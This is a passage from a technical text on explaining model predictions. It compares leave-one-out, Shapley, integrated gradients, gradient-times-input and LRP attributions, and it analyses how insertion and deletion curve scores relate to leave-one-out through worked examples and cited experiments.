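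Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, make the common criticism that occlusion fails to account for joint effects. In their example, hiding only an eye or only the mouth of a face may hardly change the prediction, although hiding both may change it a lot. They are right that occlusion would give both regions low scores, but the formula shows that leave-one-out includes interactions. Every interaction term that involves the eye enters the eye's score in full, and the score is low because the negative terms cancel the effect that the eye has on its own.

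The Shapley value, which averages a feature's effect over random orders of adding the features, uses the same terms with smaller weights. As *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) shows, adding i to a set C changes the output by the sum of m(T) over the sets T that contain i and otherwise only members of C. The whole of m(T) therefore goes to whichever member of T we add last. Each of the |T| members is equally likely to be last, so

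Shapley(i) = Σ m(T)/|T|, over all T containing i.

In the example, "not" has a Shapley value of −0.1 + 0.35 = 0.25 and "bad" has a Shapley value of −0.4 + 0.35 = −0.05. The Shapley value and the leave-one-out score of "bad" have opposite signs, although both are calculated correctly.

The Shapley values add up to 0.2, the difference between the outputs for "not bad" and for the empty review, so they satisfy a form of conservation. The leave-one-out scores add up to 0.9 because both include the pair's full 0.7. This difference between the methods grows with the size of the set. For a ten-word set, each word's leave-one-out score includes the set's whole term, while each Shapley value includes only a tenth of it, so interactions among many features affect leave-one-out scores much more than Shapley values.

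### The deletion and insertion areas

Each area in this section is the average output over n points of the curve, leaving out the empty input. The points run from 0 to n − 1 removals for deletion and from 1 to n additions for insertion. The areas in the tables for the four-word review also include the empty input, so they average n + 1 points. Including it doesn't affect which ranking does better, because the empty input gives the same output for every ranking.

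Let r(i) be the rank of feature i, with 1 for the feature that an attribution places first. On the deletion curve, m(T) is part of the output until we remove the first member of T. If that member has rank k, the term is present after 0, 1, ..., k − 1 removals, which is k of the n points. Adding this up over all the sets except the empty one gives

deletion area = m(∅) + (1/n) Σ m(T) × (smallest rank in T).

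On the insertion curve, m(T) appears only once the last member of T is in place. If that member has rank k, the term is present at n + 1 − k points, so

insertion area = m(∅) + (1/n) Σ m(T) × (n + 1 − largest rank in T).

Both formulas come from *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022). The paper's versions include the empty input and sum the points rather than averaging them.

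Leave-one-out ranks "not" above "bad". The deletion outputs in that order are 0.7 and 0.1, which average 0.4. The formula gives 0.5 + (−0.1 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 + 0.7 × 1)/2, which is also 0.4. The insertion outputs are 0.4 and 0.7, which average 0.55.

| Score | Weight of m(T) |
|---|---|
| LOO(i) | 1 if T contains i, otherwise 0 |
| Shapley(i) | 1/\|T\| if T contains i, otherwise 0 |
| Deletion area | smallest rank in T, divided by n |
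| Insertion area | n + 1 minus the largest rank in T, divided by n |

An interaction term's weight in the deletion area depends on its highest-ranked feature, while its weight in the insertion area depends on its lowest-ranked one. A positive term stops adding to the deletion area as soon as one of its features is removed, so a single high-ranked feature is enough to keep that area small. It adds much to the insertion area only if all of its features rank near the top. A negative term lowers the deletion area for longest if all of its features rank late, but a single late feature is enough to keep it out of most of the insertion curve.

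Hama and colleagues also calculate the average weights for a random ranking. For a set T, the smallest rank and n + 1 minus the largest rank both average (n + 1)/(|T| + 1). With many features, a single feature's term is therefore present at about half of the points, a pair's at a third, and a ten-feature set's at one in eleven. An interaction among ten words may change all ten leave-one-out scores but have little effect on either area, unless the ranking groups those words together.

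### When sorting by leave-one-out gives the best curves

In an additive model, all the terms for sets of two or more features are zero. The leave-one-out score and the Shapley value of feature i both equal m({i}), and the areas become

deletion area = m(∅) + (1/n) Σ LOO(i) × r(i)

insertion area = m(∅) + (1/n) Σ LOO(i) × (n + 1 − r(i)).

As in the previous section, swapping two neighbours that are in the wrong order lowers the deletion area and raises the insertion area by the same amount, the difference between their scores divided by the number of points. Sorting by leave-one-out therefore gives the best possible area on both tests. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) similarly proves that, for linear models, the methods with the best deletion score also have the best insertion score.

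For an additive model, adding the two formulas gives a total that doesn't depend on the ranking. If one method's insertion area is 0.1 higher than another's, its deletion area must be 0.1 lower, so the second test adds no information to the comparison. In the five-feature example from the previous section, the leave-one-out order has areas of 4.28 and 11.80, attribution B has 4.48 and 11.60, and both pairs add up to 16.08.

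The sizes of the attribution's scores still don't affect the insertion or deletion area, as *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) also notes. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), Møller, Ibragimov and Igel trained a network to produce attributions with good insertion and deletion areas. They state that its scores give only an order and don't reflect how far the classifier's output would fall. We could therefore conclude only that the order matches leave-one-out, apart from ties, from perfect areas on an additive model.

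Sorting by leave-one-out can also be optimal for a model with many interactions. Logistic regression adds up its features' contributions to get a logit, then converts it to a probability with a nonlinear function, so the probabilities contain interaction terms for sets of features of every size. Hama and colleagues prove that sorting by Shapley value gives the highest insertion area for any strictly increasing function of an additive model, such as logistic regression. Leave-one-out gives the same order, because removing a larger contribution always leaves a lower output. This order is also best for deletion, since the output after k removals is lowest when the k largest contributions are gone.

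Measuring the output as a probability instead of a logit changes the spacing of the leave-one-out scores. Suppose the empty input has a logit of −1 and three features add 4, 2 and 1 to it. The leave-one-out scores are then 4, 2 and 1 on the logit scale, and 0.117, 0.016 and 0.004 on the probability scale. An attribution's Pearson correlation with leave-one-out will therefore differ between the two scales, but the best feature order for the insertion and deletion curves stays the same.

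### A model with redundant features

The standards can disagree when features are redundant. Suppose the output is 1 if feature a or feature b is present (or both), plus 0.3 if feature c is present. The terms are 1 for a, 1 for b, −1 for the pair, 0.3 for c, and zero for every other set. Removing only a or only b doesn't change the output, because the other is still present. The leave-one-out scores of a, b and c are (0, 0, 0.3), and the Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5, 0.3).

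Because a and b are interchangeable, there are only three different orders to compare.

| Order | Deletion outputs | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion outputs | Insertion area (higher is better) | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c, a, b (leave-one-out) | 1.3, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.10 | 0.3, 1.3, 1.3 | 0.97 (worst) | −0.13 |
| a, b, c (Shapley) | 1.3, 1.3, 0.3 | 0.97 (best) | 1.0, 1.0, 1.3 | 1.10 | 0.13 |
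| a, c, b | 1.3, 1.3, 1.0 | 1.20 (worst) | 1.0, 1.3, 1.3 | 1.20 (best) | 0 |

The order that scores best on insertion scores worst on deletion, and the leave-one-out order is best on neither. A random order has an average area of 1.09 on each test, so leave-one-out does slightly worse than chance on deletion and clearly worse on insertion. The Shapley values have the best Δ of the three, but their Pearson correlation with the leave-one-out scores is −1.

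The leave-one-out scores are correct. If we remove one feature and leave the others in place, the output falls only when that feature is c. Removing c first therefore gives the lowest output after one removal, 1.0 instead of 1.3. But the deletion area also depends on the output after two removals, which the leave-one-out scores don't measure.

The conflict also occurs without redundancy. If a and b have an effect only when both are present, the best deletion order is again the worst insertion order.

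### Why the best orders differ

We can trace these disagreements to a single comparison. Swapping two features i and j that are next to each other in a ranking changes one point on each curve, where one of them is present and the other is not. The better order depends on which of the two gives the higher output at that point. Leave-one-out compares the same two features, since LOO(i) is larger than LOO(j) exactly when the input without j has a higher output than the input without i. The two comparisons differ only in which other features are present.

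| Comparison of i and j | Other features present |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | all of them |
| Insertion | those ranked above i and j |
| Deletion | those ranked below i and j |

If feature i gives a higher output than feature j whatever other features are present, all three comparisons agree. When every pair of features has such a consistent order, sorting by leave-one-out gives the best possible area under the curve on both the insertion and deletion tests. Additive models and logistic regression meet this condition.

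The redundant model doesn't meet it. Suppose a is ranked first. On the insertion curve, a is already present when we choose between b and c, so c should come next because it raises the output to 1.3, while b leaves it at 1.0. On the deletion curve, a is already gone, so b should come next because removing it lowers the output by 1, while removing c lowers it by only 0.3.

Hama and colleagues give a less extreme example to show that sorting by Shapley value doesn't always maximise the insertion area. Three features have terms of 3, 2 and 1, and the pair of features 1 and 2 has a negative term, which we can set to −1.5. The leave-one-out scores are 1.5, 0.5 and 1, and the Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Both methods rank feature 1 first, but leave-one-out ranks feature 3 above feature 2, while Shapley ranks feature 2 above feature 3.

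| Order | Deletion area | Insertion area | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2 (leave-one-out) | 3.17 | 3.83 (best) | 0.67 |
| 1, 2, 3 (Shapley) | 2.83 (best) | 3.67 | 0.83 |

These are the best areas among all six possible orders. Leave-one-out does better on insertion and Shapley does better on deletion, so the choice of test would determine which looks more faithful. *TreeGrad-Ranker* raises a broader doubt about using Shapley-family scores to rank features, since they average a feature's effect over many sets and the curves use only a few of those sets.

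The comparison also suggests that a deletion test that stops early should resemble leave-one-out more than an insertion test that stops early. With 100 features, the insertion test compares the highest-ranked ones on a nearly empty input, which is closer to measuring what each does alone. The deletion test compares them while nearly all the others are present, much as leave-one-out does. For the top two features, the deletion and leave-one-out comparisons are exactly the same, but removing even one feature can change the model's response to the rest.

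Sometimes no order gives the best output at every step of one curve. In the redundant model, the best single feature to remove is c, but the best two to remove are a and b. Since {a, b} doesn't contain c, no ranking can produce both results. For insertion, this problem doesn't arise if the best set of k + 1 features always contains the best set of k. Additive models satisfy this assumption, but Møller and colleagues call it "arguably unrealistic for many real world models". They also argue that anyone who presents a single attribution for an input implicitly accepts the assumption, because otherwise each k would need its own map. This is a fair objection to reading a ranking as a list of the best sets of every size. It is a weaker objection to leave-one-out scores, which describe only the removal of one feature at a time.

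Møller and colleagues also write that the insertion and deletion areas determine each other if both use the same removal rule. Their deletion formula removes the highest-ranked features last (LeRF deletion), which makes it the mirror image of insertion. Their claim therefore doesn't contradict the example above, where insertion and MoRF deletion, which removes the highest-ranked features first, favour opposite orders.

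### Signs of the conflict in trained models

Hama and colleagues tested for the same effects on a neural network that predicts invariant mass from 16 measurements of a particle collision at CERN. They explained 2,000 predictions. They removed a measurement by replacing it with its value from a reference collision. Their score is the area between the deletion or insertion curve and the straight line joining its ends, with signs chosen so that higher is better on both tests.

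For an additive model, a random order would average zero on this score. Random orders averaged 3.80 for insertion and −3.80 for deletion, with standard errors of about 0.3, when the reference was another collision picked at random. These opposite signs would follow from the formulas if negative interaction terms outweighed positive ones. Both averages were close to zero (−0.38 and −0.27) when the reference collisions were chosen to be similar to the one being explained but to have a very different prediction.

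In an additive model, the two scores would also be equal for every prediction, so their correlation across predictions would be 1. For KernelSHAP, the correlation was 0.82 with the similar references and −0.28 with the random ones, so with the random references, an explanation that did well on insertion was slightly more likely to do badly on deletion. Part of the reason is probably that the output, mass, can't be negative but can be very large, so the insertion curve has more room to rise than the deletion curve has to fall.

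The conflict had less effect on the comparison between methods. With random references, KernelSHAP had the highest average on both tests, scoring 30.4 on insertion and 11.8 on deletion. Integrated gradients ranked second of the six methods on insertion (28.4) but fourth on deletion (10.6).

Novello and colleagues found larger changes in the ranking of methods for image classifiers. They compared their method, HSIC, with ten others on 1,000 images from ImageNet. HSIC masks random groups of image patches and measures the statistical dependence between the output and whether each patch is masked. RISE also uses random masks. The table shows some of the results for the EfficientNet network.

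| Method | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.078 | 0.248 |
| HSIC | 0.094 | 0.366 |
| RISE | 0.113 | 0.439 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.164 | 0.367 |

Integrated gradients had the best deletion area on this network, but its insertion area was well below those of the other three methods in the table. RISE had the best insertion area, but most of the other methods did better on deletion. Someone who ran only one test would pick a method that does poorly on the other.

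Novello and colleagues suggest that deletion favours maps that sharply pick out the important regions, while insertion favours maps that spread the scores more widely and so include useful secondary information. The redundant model has the same pattern. Its best deletion order removes both copies of the same evidence first, and its best insertion order adds one copy and then c. If neighbouring patches of an object carry much the same evidence, a concentrated map would tend to do well on deletion and a spread-out map on insertion. These results are consistent with that explanation, but the methods differ in many other ways, so we can't tell how much of the reversal comes from redundancy.

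## Which attribution methods can equal leave-one-out scores

Matching leave-one-out scores is harder than getting a good area under an insertion or deletion curve, because the sizes of the scores matter as well as their order. Most of the methods that need less compute than leave-one-out match its scores exactly on a linear model, but each loses that exact match on a nonlinear model for a different reason.

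### Linear models

Suppose the output is a weighted sum, b + w₁x₁ + ... + wₙxₙ, and removing feature i replaces its value xᵢ with a baseline value xᵢ′. Only one term changes, so

LOO(i) = wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′).

Integrated gradients gives the same score if it uses the same baseline, because the gradient with respect to xᵢ is wᵢ everywhere between the baseline and the input. The Shapley value is also the same, as in any additive model. Gradient times input is wᵢxᵢ, which equals the leave-one-out score only if the baseline is zero.

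The plain gradient, wᵢ, doesn't depend on the feature's value. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) gives the example of a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two investments. If the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the leave-one-out scores with a zero baseline are 105,000 and 10,000, and gradient times input matches them. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, which rank the investments in the opposite order. The gradients show where to invest the next dollar, while the leave-one-out scores show how much of the predicted capital depends on each existing investment.

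If removing an investment meant resetting it to a typical customer's amount, $98,000 for the first and $500 for the second, the leave-one-out scores would be 2,100 and 5,000. Gradient times input would still give 105,000 and 10,000, so it would also get the order wrong. The plain gradient matches leave-one-out better if the removal rule adds random noise to a feature's value instead of replacing it, because the size of the change then depends on the weight and the noise. *Back to the Baseline* lists the plain gradient among the optimal methods for that rule.

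The basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gives each feature exactly its contribution wᵢxᵢ if there is no bias term b. With a bias, the result depends on the version of the rule. Suppose two features contribute 3 and 1 and the bias is 2, so the output is 6. Ancona and colleagues count the bias as one more contribution, so the bias gets 2 and the features get 3 and 1, which are their leave-one-out scores. The formula that You and colleagues use has no bias in the denominator, so the features share the whole 6 and get 4.5 and 1.5.

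### A product of three features

Transformers multiply quantities that both depend on the input, for example when they weight a token's content by its attention. You et al. illustrate the consequences with the function x₁x₂x₃, using a baseline of zero and the input (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24.

Setting any one feature to zero makes the output zero, so all three leave-one-out scores are 24. The gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂x₃ = 12, and multiplying it by x₁ = 2 gives 24. Gradient times input is also 24 for the other two features.

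Integrated gradients moves all three features from zero to their final values together. At a fraction t of the path, the gradient with respect to x₁ is 3t × 4t = 12t². The gradient averages 4 over the path, so x₁ gets 2 × 4 = 8, and the same calculation gives 8 for x₂ and x₃. The Shapley values are also 8, because they divide the product's only interaction term equally among the three features.

AttnLRP splits a product's relevance equally between its two factors, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains. If a product has relevance 24 and the network calculates it as (x₁x₂)x₃, then x₃ gets 12, and x₁ and x₂ get 6 each. If the network calculates it as x₁(x₂x₃), x₁ gets the 12 instead. For (x₁x₂)x₃, a rule comparable to CP-LRP's would hold x₁x₂ constant and give all 24 to x₃.

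| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Gradient times input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Plain gradient | 12 | 8 | 6 | 26 |
| Integrated gradients | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Shapley | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| LRP, equal split of (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| LRP, equal split of x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| LRP, x₁x₂ held constant | 0 | 0 | 24 | 24 |

The deletion outputs are 24, 0, 0, 0 and the insertion outputs are 0, 0, 0, 24 in every order, so neither curve distinguishes these attributions. Every correlation with the leave-one-out scores is undefined because those scores are constant. The methods do differ in their average absolute difference from leave-one-out, which is 0 for gradient times input and 16 for integrated gradients, Shapley and all three versions of LRP.

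### Scores that must add up

Integrated gradients, Shapley values and LRP all satisfy conservation in this example, since their scores add up to 24, the difference between the full and empty outputs. A conserving method can't equal leave-one-out on any input where the leave-one-out scores don't add up to this difference. As the previous section showed, a leave-one-out score includes the whole of every interaction term that involves the feature, so the total counts a three-feature term three times. The leave-one-out total is therefore higher than the change in output for the product, though it was lower for the previous section's redundant model (0.3 against 1.3).

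Two attribution methods can give different scores even when both sets of scores add up to the change in output. For example, if the output is x₁x₂ − x₃x₄ and every feature is 1, the leave-one-out scores are (1, 1, −1, −1) and the Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5). Both add up to zero, which is the change in output when all four features are set to 0.

A conserving method may still rank the features as leave-one-out does. Suppose we add to the product a fourth feature that contributes 5 on its own. The leave-one-out scores are (24, 24, 24, 5), the Shapley values are (8, 8, 8, 5), and their Pearson correlation is 1. If the fourth feature contributes 10 instead, the Shapley values become (8, 8, 8, 10) and the correlation drops to −1. This happens because Shapley values split the 24 among three features, leaving each with less than the fourth feature's 10, while leave-one-out gives each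 the full 24.

*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) treats conservation as essential because it makes the scores a breakdown of the prediction. The paper says that gradient and perturbation methods conserve nothing, "so what their scores represent is unspecified". Conservation is useful when someone needs the parts of a total, such as how much each feature adds to an insurance premium. But the criticism is too strong for leave-one-out, because each score is exactly the change in output when one feature is removed.

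In practice, LRP doesn't always conserve relevance. *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes that biases and stabilisers (small numbers added to denominators to avoid division by zero) absorb some of it. In transformers, attention and layer normalisation (which rescales each token's values by their spread) also break conservation. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) treats the attention weights and the normalisation's scale factor as constants, which makes both steps linear, so the basic rule conserves relevance through them. CP-LRP is based on this approach.

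AttnLRP also passes relevance back through the softmax, the function that turns raw attention scores into weights that add up to 1. According to *A Close Look*, its rule for this step is equivalent to gradient times input and doesn't conserve relevance. Suppose two raw scores are both 2, so each weight is 0.5, and the weights have received relevance of 3 and 1. The rule gives the raw scores 2 × (3 − 0.5 × 4) = 2 and 2 × (1 − 0.5 × 4) = −2, so the total falls from 4 to 0. This step is an exception to You et al.'s description of AttnLRP's rules as conserving relevance locally. The argument from totals therefore can't rule out a match between AttnLRP and leave-one-out on a particular transformer, although losing relevance is no reason to expect one.

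Lost relevance can be hard to notice. Nishankar and colleagues extended attention-aware LRP to five image networks for which nobody had published complete rules. The relevance either fell to exactly zero deep in the network or grew several times too large. The resulting maps still located objects well, because one pixel can score higher than the rest even when the scores add up to zero.

### When gradient times input is exact

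Ancona and colleagues rewrite the leave-one-out score with a zero baseline as xᵢ times an average gradient. They average the gradient as xᵢ goes from zero to its actual value and the other features stay at their actual values. Gradient times input replaces this average with the gradient at the actual input. The two scores are equal if the gradient is constant along this path, which means that the output is linear in xᵢ when the other features are fixed.

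The product x₁x₂x₃ meets this condition for every feature, even though its features interact. Integrated gradients averages over a different path, along which all the features grow together. It therefore equals the leave-one-out scores for any additive model, including one with curved responses, but not for the product.

Gradient times input fails under saturation, when the output levels off before the feature reaches its actual value. The first row of the table is an example from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017). The output rises until x = 1 and then stays flat, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero.

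| Output | Input | Leave-one-out | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(x, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x² | 3 | 9 | 18 | 9 |
| min(x₁, x₂) | (1, 3) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

In the second row, the output gets steeper as x grows, and gradient times input is twice as large as it should be. The function in the third row also comes from Sundararajan and colleagues, who compare integrated gradients with the Shapley values of (0.5, 0.5) and call the choice between them somewhat subjective. Leave-one-out agrees with neither, since it gives both features a score of 1 because setting either one to zero removes the whole output.

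A classifier's probabilities saturate when it is confident. In the previous section's example, the empty input had a logit of −1 and three features added 4, 2 and 1 to it. Gradient times input equals leave-one-out for the logit. But the probability on the full input is 0.998, and it hardly responds to small changes there.

| Scores for the probability | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
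| Leave-one-out | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Gradient times input | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.416 | 0.208 | 0.104 |

For the first feature, gradient times input gives about a twelfth of the leave-one-out score, and integrated gradients gives 3.6 times that score. Both methods still rank the features in the same order as leave-one-out and have a Pearson correlation of 0.97 with it. Either method is therefore adequate for ranking this model's features, but not for estimating how far the probability would fall if a feature were removed.

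### Implementation invariance

Equal-split LRP gives two different results for the product although the function is the same, so LRP is not implementation invariant. Sundararajan and colleagues made implementation invariance an axiom for attribution methods. They argue that an attribution assigns credit for the output to the inputs, so the steps in between shouldn't matter. Without this invariance, the explanation could depend on which of two sets of parameters training happened to reach, even if both compute the same function.

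Equivalent networks, which give the same output for every input, have identical leave-one-out scores. If a method meant to approximate leave-one-out gives them different attributions, it must be wrong about at least one of them. A researcher who studies how a network works may reasonably want different explanations for different calculations, but that is a different aim from approximating leave-one-out.

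The counterexample in *Axiomatic Attribution* has no products. It uses ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. These two networks always have the same output:

- A: ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- B: ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At the input (3, 1), the output is 1 and the leave-one-out scores are (1, −1). We apply the version of LRP that gives biases no share. In network A, the features contribute 3 and −1, so LRP splits the output of 1 into 1.5 and −0.5. In network B, the inner ReLU reduces the first contribution to 2, so LRP splits the output into 2 and −1.

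If the biases do keep their share, LRP gives (3, −1) for both networks, the same result as gradient times input. Ancona et al. prove that the two methods agree whenever ReLU is the only nonlinearity. Sarpong and Commey state the equivalence only for networks without biases. In these ReLU networks, LRP depends on the implementation because of how it treats biases. Multiplication is a separate cause of implementation dependence, as You et al. first proved for AttnLRP.

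Implementation invariance is necessary for matching leave-one-out on every network, but it isn't sufficient. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both satisfy it, yet both give 8 for the product, while leave-one-out gives 24.

### Removing several features at once

In Ancona and colleagues' definition, an attribution satisfies sensitivity-n if, for every set of n features, the scores in the set add up to the change in output when we remove the whole set. Two special cases are equalling leave-one-out, where n is 1, and conservation, where n is the number of features in the input.

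| Features removed | Fall in output | Sum of LOO scores | Sum if each score is 12 | Sum of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 12 | 8 |
| 2 | 24 | 48 | 24 | 16 |
| 3 | 24 | 72 | 36 | 24 |

Each attribution is right for exactly one set size. No attribution can be right for all three, because sensitivity-1 requires scores of 24, which are wrong for larger sets.

Leave-one-out satisfies sensitivity-n for every n exactly when the model is additive under the chosen removal rule. Ancona and colleagues state that the five methods they compare, including leave-one-out, satisfy it for every n only if the model is linear. Their proof assumes that every nonlinear model has two features that interact, but x₁² + x₂² is nonlinear and its features don't interact. Leave-one-out and integrated gradients both satisfy sensitivity-n for every n on that function.

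To measure how closely methods meet the property, Ancona and colleagues removed 100 random sets of features of each size, from one feature to about 80% of the input. For each size, they calculated the Pearson correlation between the summed scores and the changes in output, then averaged the correlations over about a thousand inputs per dataset. For sets of one feature, this estimates the LOO correlation. The correlation is a weaker test than the property because it ignores scale.

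In every experiment, the correlation for leave-one-out fell steadily as the sets grew. On a shallow network for film reviews, all the methods were equivalent and reached the maximum correlation at almost every set size, which suggests that each word contributed independently of its context. On a digit classifier that used the tanh function, gradient times input was closer to leave-one-out than the other gradient-based methods were. On Inception V3, a much larger image network, all the gradient-based methods were often wrong about whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

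They also show a deletion test on one image of a handwritten zero. Deleting pixels in leave-one-out order changed the output faster for about the first 20 pixels, after which integrated gradients did better. They conclude that leave-one-out better describes features in isolation and that integrated gradients better captures the effect of many features together. One image is weak evidence, but leave-one-out's correlation also falls steadily for larger sets, which supports their conclusion.

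### How far one score per feature can go

In *Sum-of-Parts*, You, Qu and colleagues (2023) ask how small the deletion and insertion errors can be over feature sets of every size. The deletion error for a set is the absolute difference between the sum of its features' scores and the fall in output when we remove the set. The insertion error compares the same sum with the rise in output when we add the set to an empty input. The total error adds these up over all 2ᵈ subsets of the d features.

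Their main theorem is about features that are each 1 if present and 0 if absent, in three groups of equal size, S₁, S₂ and S₃. The output is the product of all the features in S₁ and S₂ plus the product of all the features in S₂ and S₃. For any choice of one score per feature,

total insertion error ≥ (λ₁ − λ₂)ᵀc.

Here c lists the change in output for every subset, and M is a table showing which features each subset contains. λ₁ and λ₂ are any non-negative vectors that satisfy λ₁ + λ₂ = 1 in every entry and Mᵀ(λ₁ − λ₂) = 0. A second theorem gives a bound of the same form on the total deletion error for a single product of all d features.

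Neither theorem shows how fast the bound grows with d. *Sum-of-Parts* calculates the bound for up to 20 features, fits an exponential curve, and conjectures that the growth is exponential. We can confirm this directly for the deletion error of a single product. Its features are interchangeable, so giving them all the same score is optimal, and the smallest possible total error is the binomial coefficient C(d, ⌊d/2⌋) minus 1, which is 2 for three features and 184,755 for twenty.

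But the number of subsets also grows exponentially, and the average error per subset falls from 0.25 for three features to 0.18 for twenty. For the two-product function with 18 features, giving every feature a score of zero has a total insertion error of only 128 over 262,144 subsets, because both products are zero for nearly all of them. *Sum-of-Parts* concludes that per-feature models "cannot model even simple polynomials", which is right if it means that they can't do so without error. The growth of the total error doesn't show that they do worse on a typical subset as the number of features increases. A low average error isn't evidence of a useful explanation either, since scores of zero can achieve one but give no information about any feature.

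*Sum-of-Parts* also proves that scores for groups of features can eliminate the error. For x₁x₂x₃, one score of 24 for the group of all three features is enough. It counts towards the insertion sum only if all three are present, and towards the deletion sum if we remove any of them. A polynomial whose terms involve m different groups of features needs at most m group scores. With a zero baseline, these scores are the interaction terms from the previous section, so we can calculate the leave-one-out scores from them.

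## Whether a good curve score implies agreement with leave-one-out

Suppose a cheap attribution method gets the same curve score as leave-one-out, and someone concludes that it approximates leave-one-out. The reasoning behind this conclusion has three premises:

1. The curve score depends on what leave-one-out measures.
2. Leave-one-out's order gets the best curve score, or close to it.
3. Only orders similar to leave-one-out's can score as well as it does.

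The conclusion follows from premise 3 alone, but people usually believe premise 3 because of premises 1 and 2. Perhaps few other orders could equal leave-one-out if it had the highest possible score, but very different orders may equal or beat it if its score is only moderate.

### What leave-one-out is guaranteed to maximise

Zhou and Shah call a metric value-agnostic if any two attributions that rank the features identically get the same score. For a sentence of L words, such a metric has at most L! values, one for each ranking of the words. They say an attribution solves a metric if no other attribution scores higher on it.

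Their first theorem is that leave-one-out solves two value-agnostic metrics. The first is the Spearman correlation between an attribution's scores and the drops in output from removing each word alone. Leave-one-out's scores are those drops, so its correlation is 1. The second is how often removing the top-ranked word changes the model's decision. Leave-one-out's top-ranked word is the one whose removal lowers the predicted class's probability most, so if removing some single word changes the decision, removing that one should too.

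The result about decisions holds only for two classes. Suppose a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. Removing one word changes them to 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, and removing another changes them to 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. The first word has the higher leave-one-out score, but only removing the second changes the decision. Zhou and Shah's experiments use a two-class model, so this problem doesn't affect their results.

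Both metrics use only the outputs for the full input and for inputs with one word missing. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are value-agnostic too, but they also depend on inputs with many words missing, and the theorem doesn't cover them. An attribution's two curves include only two of the inputs with one word missing, so a second model could have different leave-one-out scores for 17 words of a 19-word sentence and still produce identical curves for that attribution.

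Leave-one-out scores also don't determine the best order. The earlier model with two redundant features has leave-one-out scores of (0, 0, 0.3), and so does an additive model in which only the third feature matters. The best deletion order starts with the third feature in the additive model, but with the other two in the redundant model. No rule that uses only the leave-one-out scores can find the best order for both, so premise 1 is true only in a weak sense.

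### How close leave-one-out comes to the best score

A 19-word sentence has about 10¹⁷ possible word rankings, too many to try, so Zhou and Shah use beam search, which builds a ranking from the top down. At each step, the search extends every partial ranking it has kept with each remaining word, then keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring results, called the beam size. This works for Δ (comprehensiveness minus sufficiency) because Δ is a sum with one term per step, and each term depends only on the words ranked up to that step.

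They ran the search with a beam size of 100 on a RoBERTa transformer language model trained to classify the sentiment of film-review sentences. The test sentences came from the SST dataset and averaged 19 words. Leave-one-out and the curves used the same removal rule.

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Δ (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched order | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
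| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Plain gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

Premise 2 is false for this model, because leave-one-out achieves only 65% of the improvement over a random order that the order found by beam search achieves, compared with 90% for LIME. Beam search can miss the best order, so leave-one-out's true shortfall may be larger.

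Nearly all of the shortfall is in comprehensiveness, the score from the deletion curve. Leave-one-out achieves 90% of the searched order's improvement over random on sufficiency but only 56% on comprehensiveness. The likely reason is redundancy. If a review contains several strongly positive words, one of them may be enough to restore the prediction, but we have to remove all of them to destroy it. Leave-one-out removes only one word at a time, so it may score each of them low.

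### Recomputing the scores after each removal

Leave-one-out gives the best first step of a deletion curve, since no other single removal lowers the output more. After that step the model has a different input, and the original scores may no longer be right for it. Finding the best second removal requires computing leave-one-out scores again on the shortened input, and the same is true after every later removal. This procedure, called greedy search, needs n(n + 1)/2 runs for n features, not counting the run on the full input. For a sentence of 19 words that is 190 runs, compared with 19 for ordinary leave-one-out.

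With a beam size of 1, Zhou and Shah's search is greedy, although it chooses each word by its effect on both the insertion and deletion curves instead of on deletion alone. Its Δ of 0.697 closes 91% of the gap between leave-one-out and the search with a beam size of 100. On this model, leave-one-out's low score therefore seems to come mostly from scoring the words once and using those scores for the whole curve.

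Greedy search isn't always optimal either. In the redundant model, greedy deletion still removes the third feature first, because removing just one of the other two has no effect.

### The claim that value zeroing is an upper bound

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Grad-ELLM*, state premise 2 explicitly for value zeroing, a form of leave-one-out that masks or zeroes one token at a time and measures how much the model's internal representations change. They argue that value zeroing "should theoretically be the upper bound" for deletion and insertion tests that measure changes in probability, because it directly measures the causal effect of zeroing a feature.

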